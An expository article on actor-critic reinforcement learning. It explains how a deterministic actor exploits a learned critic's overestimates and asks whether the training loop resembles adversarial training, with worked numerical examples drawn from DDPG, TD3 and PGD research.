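# Whether retraining the critic on new experience corrects the errors an actor exploits

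## How an actor learns from a critic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor chooses an action in each situation. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from an action, and the algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predictions. Since the critic is only an approximation, some of its predictions are too high, and training pulls the actor towards these overrated actions as readily as towards good ones. But the algorithm also keeps collecting experience with the changed actor and retraining the critic on it, and that experience can include what actually followed from the overrated actions. Whether the retraining removes the errors depends on what the algorithm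 fits the critic to.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard setting divides time into discrete steps. At each step the program observes a state s and picks an action a. For a simulated robot, the state might be the angles and velocities of its joints, and the action might be the torque to apply at each joint. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and the next state s′. In the simulated running tasks of *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), the reward favoured forward movement and penalised hard impacts. In this setting the reward is a measurement from the environment, whereas in some other systems a model of human preferences produces it. The usual theory also assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

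A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, since a lunge may gain some speed and then end in a fall. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given point onwards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an episode gives rewards of 1, 0 and 5 before it ends. The return from the start is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and the return from the second step is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The return from the start can also be calculated as 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, because a return equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

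A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be stochastic, giving a probability for each action, or deterministic, in which case it is a function μ(s) that gives one action for each state. Two value functions describe how well a policy does. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the program follows the policy throughout. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the program takes action a in state s, even if the policy would choose differently, and follows the policy afterwards. For a deterministic policy, V(s) equals Q(s, μ(s)). If V(s) is 5.05 and an action b has Q(s, b) = 6, the policy would do better to choose b in that state. Both functions are defined for a particular policy, so their correct values change when the policy changes.

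The bookkeeping rule for returns carries over to Q, where it goes by the name of the Bellman equation. For a deterministic policy it reads

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) ]

where E stands for the average over whatever randomness the environment contains.

### The actor-critic loop

The algorithm does not know the true Q. It has to estimate the function from experience, and the estimate is the critic. Training then cycles through four steps:

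1. Act. The actor chooses an action for the current state, usually with some random noise on top, and the environment responds with a reward and a next state. A stretch of experience from running the policy in this way is a rollout.
2. Store. The program saves the transition (s, a, r, s′).
3. Refit the critic. Training adjusts the critic so that its predictions for stored states and actions come closer to target values, which the algorithm computes with the help of the stored rewards.
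4. Update the actor. Training adjusts the actor so that the critic's prediction for the actor's own choice goes up.

The cycle then repeats with the new actor. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe this alternation between evaluating the current policy and improving it as common to most model-free algorithms (those that don't use a model of the environment). In practice, the critic takes a small step towards the values of the current policy and the actor takes a small step towards actions the critic scores higher, without either being fully trained before the other is updated.

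With only a handful of possible actions, a program needs no actor. It can compute the critic's prediction for each action and pick the action with the largest, as the Deep Q-Network (DQN) did when it learned to play Atari games. Torques, however, vary continuously. Cutting them into a few settings does not help much, because, as Lillicrap and colleagues point out, an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and finer control needs far more. Searching the continuous range for the best action at every time step would be too slow, so the actor is trained to replace that search. Once its training has gone well, μ(s) should lie close to the action that maximises the critic's prediction in state s.

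### Following the critic's slope

To update the actor, the algorithm needs to know in which direction to move the actor's parameters, written θ. Silver and colleagues supplied the answer for deterministic policies. If J is the expected return from the starting states, then

dJ/dθ = E[ ∂μ(s)/∂θ × ∂Q(s, a)/∂a ], at a = μ(s)

with the average running over the states that the policy visits, weighted by the discount. This is the deterministic policy gradient. The factor ∂Q/∂a is the slope of the value with respect to the action: how much the expected return would change if the action changed slightly. The factor ∂μ/∂θ measures how much the action changes when a parameter of the actor changes slightly. Their product, by the chain rule, gives the effect of the parameter on the return. In words, the actor follows the critic's slope with respect to the action.

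Suppose the action a is a single number and the critic's prediction in state s is 10 − (a − 2)², which peaks at a = 2. The actor has one parameter, θ, and computes a = θs. With s = 0.5 and θ = 2, it proposes a = 1, where the critic's slope is 2. Raising θ by one unit raises the action by 0.5, so the gradient with respect to θ is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 takes θ to 2.1 and the action to 1.05, and the critic's prediction rises from 9 to about 9.10. The update uses no reward and no action other than the one the actor currently proposes, so the actor learns about the environment only through the critic's shape around that action. The gradient obtained by passing the critic's slope back into the policy is called a pathwise gradient.

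Older policy gradient methods use a stochastic policy instead. They sample actions and shift probability towards those with higher estimated value, which means averaging over actions as well as states. Silver and colleagues note that this may take more samples, especially when actions have many dimensions. Their own formula, for a deterministic policy, contains no derivative of the state distribution, even though changing the actor changes which states the program visits. They proved that, under smoothness conditions, the formula is still the exact gradient of the expected return. Until then, the common belief was that a deterministic policy had no such gradient, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

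The theorem uses the true Q, but an algorithm has only the critic's estimate of it. Silver and colleagues warn that with this substitution, the update may not follow the true gradient and may not even point uphill. They describe a restricted class of critics that would preserve the gradient. One condition is that the critic's slopes, rather than its values, match the true ones as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. A critic can have nearly correct values and still have badly wrong slopes. For example, an error that rises from zero to 0.1 across an action range of 0.01 hardly affects the critic's average accuracy, but it adds 10 to the slope there. Fitting a large neural network to values doesn't guarantee that its slopes will be accurate.

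### DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues built the deterministic policy gradient into an algorithm for large neural networks called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG is a convenient running example because it has few parts, though it is no longer the strongest method of its kind. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) credits TD3, a modified DDPG from 2018, with substantially better stability and final performance. It also lists soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps a stochastic actor, among the most widely used algorithms for continuous control. Both are still variations on the same design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies following the critic's action-gradient as the core idea of both DDPG and TD3, and *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) includes DDPG among the state-of-the-art algorithms it reviews.

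Actor-critic training tends to fail when neural networks are added without other changes. Successive transitions are similar, but the usual training methods assume independent samples. The critic's targets also shift whenever the critic is updated. DDPG addresses each problem with a technique from DQN.

The remedy for correlated samples is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions. In the experiments it held a million of them and discarded the oldest when full. At every time step the algorithm trains on a random batch from the buffer (64 transitions when the state is a short list of numbers such as joint angles) instead of on the latest transition alone. Many of the stored actions come from earlier versions of the actor. They remain usable because the reward and next state that follow an action depend on the environment, not on which policy picked the action. Algorithms that can learn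 from other policies' data are called off-policy. According to OpenAI's tutorial page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the networks overfit and training breaks if the buffer keeps only the most recent data, while keeping too much old data can slow learning.

A deterministic actor always outputs the same action in a given state, so DDPG adds noise to the action before carrying it out, in order to explore others. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that changes gradually from step to step, so that a push in one direction lasts long enough to move a body with momentum. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) found that this brought no benefit over independent Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise are centred on the actor's output, so new data gathers around the actions the actor currently outputs. Experimenters switch the noise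 off when testing the finished policy.

To refit the critic, written Q_w for a network with parameters w, the algorithm computes a target y for each transition in the batch:

y = r + γQ_w′(s′, μ_θ′(s′))

The critic loss is the average of (Q_w(s, a) − y)² over the batch, and a gradient step on w reduces it. The primes on w and θ mark the target networks, which are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor. After each update the algorithm moves the copies a small fraction τ of the way towards the originals:

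w′ ← τw + (1 − τ)w′, and likewise for θ′

Lillicrap and colleagues set τ to 0.001. If the original networks stayed fixed, the copies would close 63 per cent of the gap in about a thousand updates. Without the copies, every change to the critic would immediately change the values it is trained to match, and training is then prone to diverge. The delay slows the spread of new information through the critic, but in the experiments the benefit outweighed this drawback. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the physics scores 1, DDPG averaged 0.90 over five runs on a running task called cheetah. The earlier deterministic algorithm, with a replay buffer but no target networks, averaged −0.01. On one of the reaching tasks, however, the older method did about equally well (1.01 against 0.98).

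The actor loss is shorter. In the form that *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) gives, it is the negative of the critic's average prediction at the actor's own actions:

actor loss = −E[ Q_w(s, μ_θ(s)) ]

Lowering this loss raises the critic's prediction, and its gradient is the deterministic policy gradient with the critic used in place of the true Q. The states again come from the replay buffer. OpenAI stresses that the update treats the critic's parameters as constants. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by inflating the critic's predictions without improving the actor.

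The critic loss and the actor loss use the same states but different actions. The critic loss compares predictions with targets at the stored action a, which the program took. The actor loss evaluates the critic at the on-policy action μ(s), which the current actor would take in that state. This action may not be in the buffer, in which case the critic extrapolates from whatever nearby data it has.

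### What the critic is trained to match

DDPG trains its critic towards a target, y, that combines one measured reward with a prediction of the rewards that follow, rather than towards complete returns. A slow-moving copy of the critic makes this prediction for the next state and the action that the target actor would take there. Training a critic towards a target that includes its own later prediction is called bootstrapping. At the last step of an episode, OpenAI's version of the algorithm drops the prediction and uses the reward alone as the target.

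The measured reward can be a very small share of the critic's training target. Lillicrap and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. In an endless task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the true return is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A critic that has learned this value correctly trains on targets of 1 + 0.99 × 100, of which 1 is measured and 99 is predicted.

The alternative, Monte Carlo evaluation, is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed, and fit the critic to the total. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and 5, the target for the first step would be 5.05. DDPG's target for the same step would be 1 plus 0.9 times the critic's current prediction for the second state, even if that prediction is wrong. Other methods add up several measured rewards and use the critic's prediction for the rest.

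Lillicrap and colleagues compared their trained critics' predictions with the returns on test episodes. The predictions matched the returns well on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and less well on harder ones, although the actors still learned to perform the harder tasks competently. So critics do contain errors, and some of those errors will be overestimates that the actor can exploit. When the actor exploits one, the program tries the overrated action, the environment returns a real reward and a real next state, and the transition goes into the buffer. The question is whether the error goes away when the algorithm next refits the critic.

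## How an actor exploits a critic's overestimates

An actor can end up with overrated actions even when the critic's errors average out to zero. If the algorithm picks actions by their predicted values, it picks overestimated actions more often than underestimated ones. Researchers call this maximisation bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed it for Q-learning, which has no actor and is the basis of DQN.

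### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning trains its value function towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Suppose that each prediction equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero. Then

E[ max (Q(s′, a′) + error) ] ≥ max Q(s′, a′)

This happens because the largest prediction is always at least as large as the prediction for the truly best action, and that prediction is correct on average.

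If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and each prediction has an independent error from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the ten predictions average 0, but the largest of them averages about 1.54. Bootstrapping then multiplies this bias. Suppose the environment never gives any reward, so every true value is 0, and fresh errors of the same kind arise at every backup, the step in which the algorithm computes one state's value from the next state's. If the stored predictions are already too high by b on average, the new targets are too high by γ(b + 1.54), where γ is the discount factor. The bias stops growing when b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ), or about 152 when γ is 0.99.

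The bias is usually smaller in real tasks, because the example assumes that all ten actions are exactly tied, and ties make the bias as large as possible. Thrun and Schwartz considered errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The largest of n tied predictions is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.82 for ten actions and ε = 1. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, that action always has the highest prediction and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected little bias in games, where few moves are good, and a lot in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places. Continuous control looks more like navigation, since two nearly identical torques usually have nearly identical values.

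The bias can also reverse the order of the values. In a task with a single reward at a goal, discounting makes the correct values fall with distance from the goal, while the accumulated bias makes the predictions rise. Thrun and Schwartz showed that with a bias of c at every step (before discounting), Q-learning should fail to find the best policy once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). For five actions and ε = 0.1, the limit on γ is 0.9375. They then trained a simulated robot with five movements to reach a goal around an obstacle. Even with the best-performing function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker approximators, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. Their theory assumes independent errors, but they concede that real approximators' errors are generally not independent, which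 would change the size of the bias.

### From a maximum to a gradient

DDPG's target uses the critic's prediction at the target actor's next action, rather than a maximum over actions. If the actor chose actions independently of the critic's errors, those errors would average out. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) adds the same zero-mean noise to two kinds of target. The noise leads to overestimation when the target takes the maximum over actions, but has minimal impact when the target averages over the policy's own actions.

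DDPG trains its actor to increase the critic's prediction, so the actor's choice depends on the critic's errors. Suppose the true value of an action a is 10 − a², and the actor already outputs the best action, a = 0. The critic predicts 10 − a² + ea, where e is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The critic is correct at a = 0, and its error at every other action averages zero over the two cases. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the action to 0.1 if e is 1 and to −0.1 if e is −1. In both cases, the predicted value is 10.09 and the true value is 9.99. If the actor continues to the action with the highest prediction, 0.5 or −0.5, the prediction rises to 10.25 and the true value falls to 9.75. The critic overestimates the chosen action in both cases because the actor moves in whichever direction the error is positive.

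Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general version of this for deterministic policy gradients. Their proof compares two updates of the same actor. One follows the approximate critic's gradient and produces an actor μ_approx. The other is hypothetical, since it follows the gradient of the true value function, and it produces μ_true. Write C(μ) for the critic's average prediction at the actions of μ, and T(μ) for the average true value of those actions. For a small enough step, the argument runs as follows:

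- C(μ_approx) ≥ C(μ_true), because μ_approx took the step that raises the critic's prediction fastest.
- T(μ_true) ≥ T(μ_approx), because μ_true took the step that raises the true value fastest.
- C(μ_true) ≥ T(μ_true), by assumption: on average, the critic does not underrate the actor that the true gradient would have produced.

Chained together, these give

C(μ_approx) ≥ C(μ_true) ≥ T(μ_true) ≥ T(μ_approx)

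so the critic's average prediction for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value. The true value here is that of taking the new actor's action once and following the old policy afterwards, which is how the deterministic policy gradient evaluates a change. If the critic's gradient points in exactly the true direction, the two updated actors are the same and the update itself adds no overestimation.

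#### Do the premises hold?

The proof requires a small step because a gradient gives the steepest direction only locally. Over a longer step, the critic's surface may curve, and a different direction may lead higher. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee overestimation for larger steps, though it can still occur, as the example with the parabola shows. How small the step must be depends on the curvature of both functions, which nobody knows during training.

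The proof also normalises the gradients so that both updates move the actor's parameters the same distance. Without normalisation, the proof can fail when the critic is too flat. If the critic's slope has the right direction but only half the true steepness, the update along its gradient covers half the distance, and the critic may predict a higher value at the end of the longer, true step. In a supplement, Fujimoto and colleagues drop the normalisation and assume instead that the critic is correct on average for every actor along a stretch of the path from the current actor in the true gradient's direction. This rules out a critic that is too flat. They call the condition slightly stronger, but it is hard for a neural network to meet because it requires exact agreement along the whole stretch, even if only on average. Their experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each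 parameter separately, so neither version of the proof describes the actual update exactly.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the critic does not underrate μ_true. If the critic in the parabola example were 5 lower everywhere, its prediction after one step would be 5.09 against a true value of 9.99. The actor would still have followed the error, but the result would be an underestimate. TD3 trains on the lower of two critics' predictions, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) argues that this can produce underestimation in practice. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats underestimation as a problem alongside overestimation and reports that the effects of the two biases vary with the environment. In the experiments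 with a modified training loss in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026), the average bias at the end of training was negative in every setting, with or without the modification. I would not rely on those figures, because each setting had only two runs and the cheetah's average scores were negative on a task where competent policies score in the thousands.

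Part of the proof survives even when the critic is too low overall. Combining the two inequalities that rest on the steepest direction gives

C(μ_approx) − T(μ_approx) ≥ C(μ_true) − T(μ_true)

The critic's error is at least as high at the actions the actor moved to as at the actions it should have moved to. In the lowered example, the error rises from −5 to −4.9. An actor can therefore exploit even a critic that underestimates every action, by moving to the actions the critic underestimates least. A test that only checks whether the average prediction exceeds the average return would miss this.

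The proof shows the sign of the bias but not its size. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that a single update may add very little bias, but they are concerned about repeated updates. The actor shifts toward an action that the critic overrates, the critic's next targets include the inflated prediction for that action, and the action may look better still at the next update. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives an upper bound on the overestimation in one Bellman update, assuming that the tails of the critic's random errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

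### Measurements on DDPG

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether the bias appears in practice by training DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. The critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both robots.

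This comparison uses measured rewards to the end of each episode, so it does not depend on the critic's own predictions. But different causes can produce the same pair of curves, with the same average gap. The actor may have moved towards actions that the critic overestimated, or the critic may have overestimated most actions, including those the actor never favoured.

A further experiment on Hopper comes closer to separating them. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with target networks that followed the originals at different speeds (τ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1). At τ = 1 the copies match the originals after every update, which is equivalent to having no target networks. They ran each setting once with a fixed policy and once with a policy that kept learning from the critic, and tracked the estimated value of a randomly selected state.

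With the fixed policy, removing the target networks made the value estimates more volatile, but the estimates converged similarly however fast the target networks updated. With the learning policy, the estimates diverged wildly when the target networks updated quickly.

The critic makes mistakes in both conditions, but with a fixed policy these are ordinary errors. Overestimating an action does not make the policy choose it more often, so the critic's targets keep using the same actions whether the predictions for them are too high or too low. Once the policy learns from the critic, an overestimate changes which action the policy outputs, and the next targets use the critic's prediction at the new action. The errors that enter the targets are therefore disproportionately overestimates. These are exploited errors, and the difference between the two conditions suggests that exploitation turned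 tolerable noise into divergence. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which poor policies make the value estimates diverge and inaccurate estimates make the policies poor.

However, exploitation may not explain the whole contrast. A learning policy also changes the correct values and the states the robot visits, and a critic may struggle with a moving target even if nobody exploits its errors. A stricter control would replay the sequence of policies from another training run, so that the policy changes just as much but not in response to this critic's mistakes. The experiment also covers only one robot. And since slow target networks restrained the divergence, the values exploded because of exploitation combined with targets that immediately passed on each new error, not because of exploitation alone.

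### When the critic is only a baseline

Unlike DDPG, which gives the actor nothing but the critic's slope, some algorithms use a critic in a way that leaves nothing to exploit. They keep a stochastic policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s, and update it with

dJ/dθ = E[ (R − b(s)) × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ ]

R is the complete return after the action in a rollout, and b(s) is a baseline, usually a critic's estimate of V(s). The score, ∂ log π/∂θ, is the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely. The update makes an action more likely when its return exceeds the baseline and less likely when its return falls below it.

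It may seem that a wrong baseline would push the policy in a wrong direction. It doesn't, on average. The baseline's contribution to the gradient in state s is, apart from a minus sign,

Σ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ

with the sum running over actions. Since b(s) is the same for every action, it can move outside the sum. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so the factor π(a|s) cancels. What remains is

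b(s) × Σ ∂π(a|s)/∂θ = b(s) × ∂(Σ π(a|s))/∂θ = b(s) × ∂1/∂θ = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the same argument works for continuous actions with an integral in place of the sum, under standard regularity conditions.

For a concrete case, let a policy choose action A with probability p = 0.8 and action B otherwise, and let the returns be 5 for A and 3 for B. Raising p increases the expected return at a rate of 5 − 3 = 2. The score with respect to p is 1/0.8 for A and −1/0.2 for B, so the average update with baseline b is

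0.8 × (5 − b)/0.8 − 0.2 × (3 − b)/0.2 = (5 − b) − (3 − b) = 2

whatever b is. With b = 4.6, the correct average return, a single sample gives an update of 0.5 or 8. With b = 100, it gives −118.75 or 485. Both pairs average to 2 when weighted by their probabilities, but the second is far noisier. A bad baseline slows learning down without creating an incentive to choose overrated actions, since its error is the same for all of them.

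The result has two conditions. The baseline must not depend on the sampled action, and the return must be complete.

If the baseline b depends on the action, it can no longer be moved outside the sum, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that it can then introduce bias. The dependence can be indirect. A common method in language-model training samples G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so the baseline depends partly on the reward of the answer being evaluated. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that this does little harm. Compared with a baseline that averages only the other answers, it scales the gradient by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction.

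Incomplete returns are a more serious matter, because they bring the critic back into the actor's objective. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, compare complete returns with shorter estimates such as

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The term V(s) is a harmless baseline, but errors in V(s′) can distort the update because the next state depends on the action. Suppose that in the example above, A ends the episode with a reward of 5, while B gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state from which no more reward will come. The critic wrongly predicts 10 for that state. With γ = 0.9, B now scores 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and the average update changes from 2 to 5 − 12 = −7. The critic's error therefore shifts the policy towards B.

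Adding up more measured rewards before using the critic's prediction weakens the effect. After k steps, that prediction has a weight of γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 an error of 10 contributes 9.9 after one step and about 3.7 after a hundred. Schulman and colleagues blend estimates of different lengths with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the estimate is the complete return minus the baseline, and errors in V cause no bias, though they can at any lower λ. But complete returns are noisier because they include the luck of every later action and random event. Schulman and colleagues therefore accept some bias to reduce noise, even though they regard bias as more harmful because an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor policy however much data it has, whereas more samples reduce noise.

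An error in the critic harms the actor's update only to the extent that it differs between actions. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) derives a corresponding result in a specialised continuous-time setting, where the bias in the actor's update direction depends on the critic's error weighted by the score. An exact critic is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased update direction.

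### Why pathwise gradients are exposed

Pathwise gradients offer no such protection. Write the critic as the true value plus an error, Q_w(s, a) = Q(s, a) + e(s, a). The actor's update is then the true gradient plus

E[ ∂μ(s)/∂θ × ∂e(s, a)/∂a ], at a = μ(s)

An error that is the same for every action has zero slope, so it doesn't bias the actor's update, just as it wouldn't in a baseline. But a critic that takes the action as an input will almost always have errors that vary with the action. The update has no sum over action probabilities to cancel these errors and no measured return to correct them. The actor therefore follows the gradient of the error together with that of the true value, much as researchers construct adversarial examples by following a network's gradient to inputs on which it fails.

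Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, illustrate the trade-off between score-based and pathwise gradients on a two-dimensional test function. They trained one policy with a score-based gradient estimated from sampled values, and three with pathwise gradients: one through the true function, one through an accurate learned approximation and one through an inaccurate one. The score-based policy moved erratically. All three pathwise policies moved smoothly, even the one that followed the inaccurate approximation, so smooth progress doesn't show that the critic is accurate. They conclude that pathwise learning needs either the true gradient or a strong approximation of it.

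An actor can still exploit the critic's overestimates when the algorithm uses the score instead of the slope. If the algorithm multiplies the score by a learned Q_w(s, a) rather than by a measured return, an overrated action still becomes more probable. Using the critic as a baseline protects against this because the measured return ranks the actions independently of the critic.

An actor that is exposed to the critic's errors can still learn well. REPPO, an algorithm proposed by Voelcker and colleagues, uses pathwise gradients but trains its critic only on fresh rollouts from the current policy, with targets that combine many measured rewards. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, on the grounds that the critic is accurate only near the data it has seen. Voelcker and colleagues compared REPPO with PPO, a widely used score-based algorithm, on two collections of simulated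 robot tasks. By the end of training, about four in five REPPO runs had reached a high performance threshold and stayed above it, roughly 40 percentage points more than for PPO. REPPO did this without target networks or a second critic to limit overestimates.

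## Whether the actor-critic loop is a form of adversarial training

An actor that follows the slope of the critic's error resembles an attack on an image classifier. A standard defence against such attacks is adversarial training, which generates inputs that fool the model, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. The actor-critic loop seems to do the same with actions that the critic overrates. If the comparison holds, the critic should become harder to exploit as it trains, just as adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool.

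### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, in the most damaging direction, so that a model gets it wrong, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such inputs exist because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by 0.01 × 0.5 × 784 = 3.92, yet nobody would notice the change in the image. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues believed they are close enough for the same thing to happen.

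Their method of attack takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output for the image x is from the correct label. Each pixel moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

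Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary images and to adversarial versions of them, which they kept regenerating against the current network. The error rate on adversarial images fell to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2 or 90.4 per cent on adversarial images, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, so such changes rarely expose the errors that a directed search finds.

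Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one objective. For a model with parameters w,

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label of x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed images. If this loss is close to zero, no change in S to the original images can fool the model.

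To solve the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has gone further than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times.

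A search of this kind could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

Their digit classifier, trained against 40-step attacks with ε = 0.3, was right on 98.8 per cent of ordinary images and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. A normally trained network scored 6.4 per cent under even the single-step attack. The defence worked less well on small colour photographs, with 87.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8 per cent under attack. Accuracy on digits also fell sharply once the attack went slightly beyond the ε used in training. Networks trained only on single-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle those particular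 images but had no resistance to PGD.

For the method to work, four conditions have to hold:

- A search finds inputs that the model gets wrong.
- Those inputs receive correct labels.
- Training refits the model on them.
- The model's error then falls at those inputs and at others nearby.

### What the actor searches for

An adversarial attack on a classifier uses the correct label to compute the loss, so it directly seeks inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The actor's update doesn't use the correct value. It follows the critic's gradient, part of which may reflect real differences in value between actions.

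Suppose three actions are available in a state. The critic predicts values of 4 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, and the true values are 1, 10 and 12. An adversary seeking the critic's largest error would pick C, which the critic undervalues by 6. An actor that has learned to maximise the critic's prediction picks B, whose predicted value is correct. The program then tries B and learns nothing new about the critic's errors.

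Unlike an adversary, an actor can succeed without exploiting any error, because the critic correctly predicts high returns for some actions. The only errors it exploits are overestimates. Action C is the best action, but the critic underrates it, so the actor avoids it, and the program might try it only because of exploration noise. An underestimate can therefore persist in the actor-critic loop, whereas adversarial training against the squared error would correct underestimates as readily as overestimates.

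Still, the search for high predictions does find errors. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes the repeated actor updates as in effect an "adversarial search for overestimated values". This description fits better as the policy improves. When the actor is far from a good action, the true value may rise steeply, and most of the critic's slope may come from that rise. At a peak of the true value, as in the earlier parabola example, the true slope is zero, so the actor follows only the slope of the error.

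The actor's search is also weaker than PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 fresh steps for every digit, whereas DDPG updates the actor by one small step after each critic update, and that step has to serve all states because they share one network. Even with a weak search, the loop could still be a form of adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong et al., 2020) found that single-step attacks work as well as PGD for training if they start from a random point. It also identified a failure mode that may explain why earlier attempts at single-step training failed.

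### Labels and refitting

Adversarial training of a classifier gives an altered image the same label as the original, on the assumption that a small change cannot turn a 3 into an 8. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with active learning, in which a program chooses inputs and asks a human to label them, except that a rule for copying labels replaces the human. Copying labels would not work for a critic, because its purpose is to predict how value differs between actions.

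The actor-critic loop is closer to real active learning in that the environment helps supply the label. When the program tries an overrated action, the environment returns the resulting reward and next state, even if the action is unlike anything in the buffer. But with bootstrapping, the label is only partly measured, because it combines the observed reward with the critic's own estimate of the next state's value.

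Most of the actions that the actor moves towards during training never get a label. At each DDPG update, the algorithm computes the actor's actions in 64 stored states and adjusts the actor to raise the critic's predictions for them. The program carries out only one action, with noise added, in its current state. The other proposed actions influence the actor and may later enter the critic's targets, but the program never observes their outcomes. In adversarial training, by contrast, every input the search finds has a label.

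The actor-critic loop clearly meets the requirement to refit, but it gives new evidence much less weight than adversarial training does. Half of the loss in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments came from adversarial images, and Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with an adversarial version. With DDPG's full buffer and random batches of 64, a new transition has about a 6 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the next thousand batches. Early in training, when the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, it would appear about six times. The actor usually keeps choosing similar actions for a while, so related transitions accumulate, but by then the actor has had many more updates in which to exploit the error.

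### A direct test of the critic

Experiments can test whether the critic's error falls around the actor's choices. Voelcker and colleagues came close to doing this by applying PGD to a critic's action input. They used three tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to stand, walk or run, and made one round of critic and actor updates per environment step. One version of the algorithm trained the critic only on real transitions. The other also used a small amount of synthetic data from a learned model of the environment, which predicted what would follow if the current actor's action were taken in a stored state.

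At intervals during training, they took the actor's action μ(s), searched for a perturbed action ã, and measured

| Q_w(s, μ(s)) − Q_w(s, ã) |

The larger this difference, the more an attacker can change the critic's prediction by altering the action. The difference was larger for the critic without synthetic data throughout training on the running task, and in the middle of training on the standing and walking tasks.

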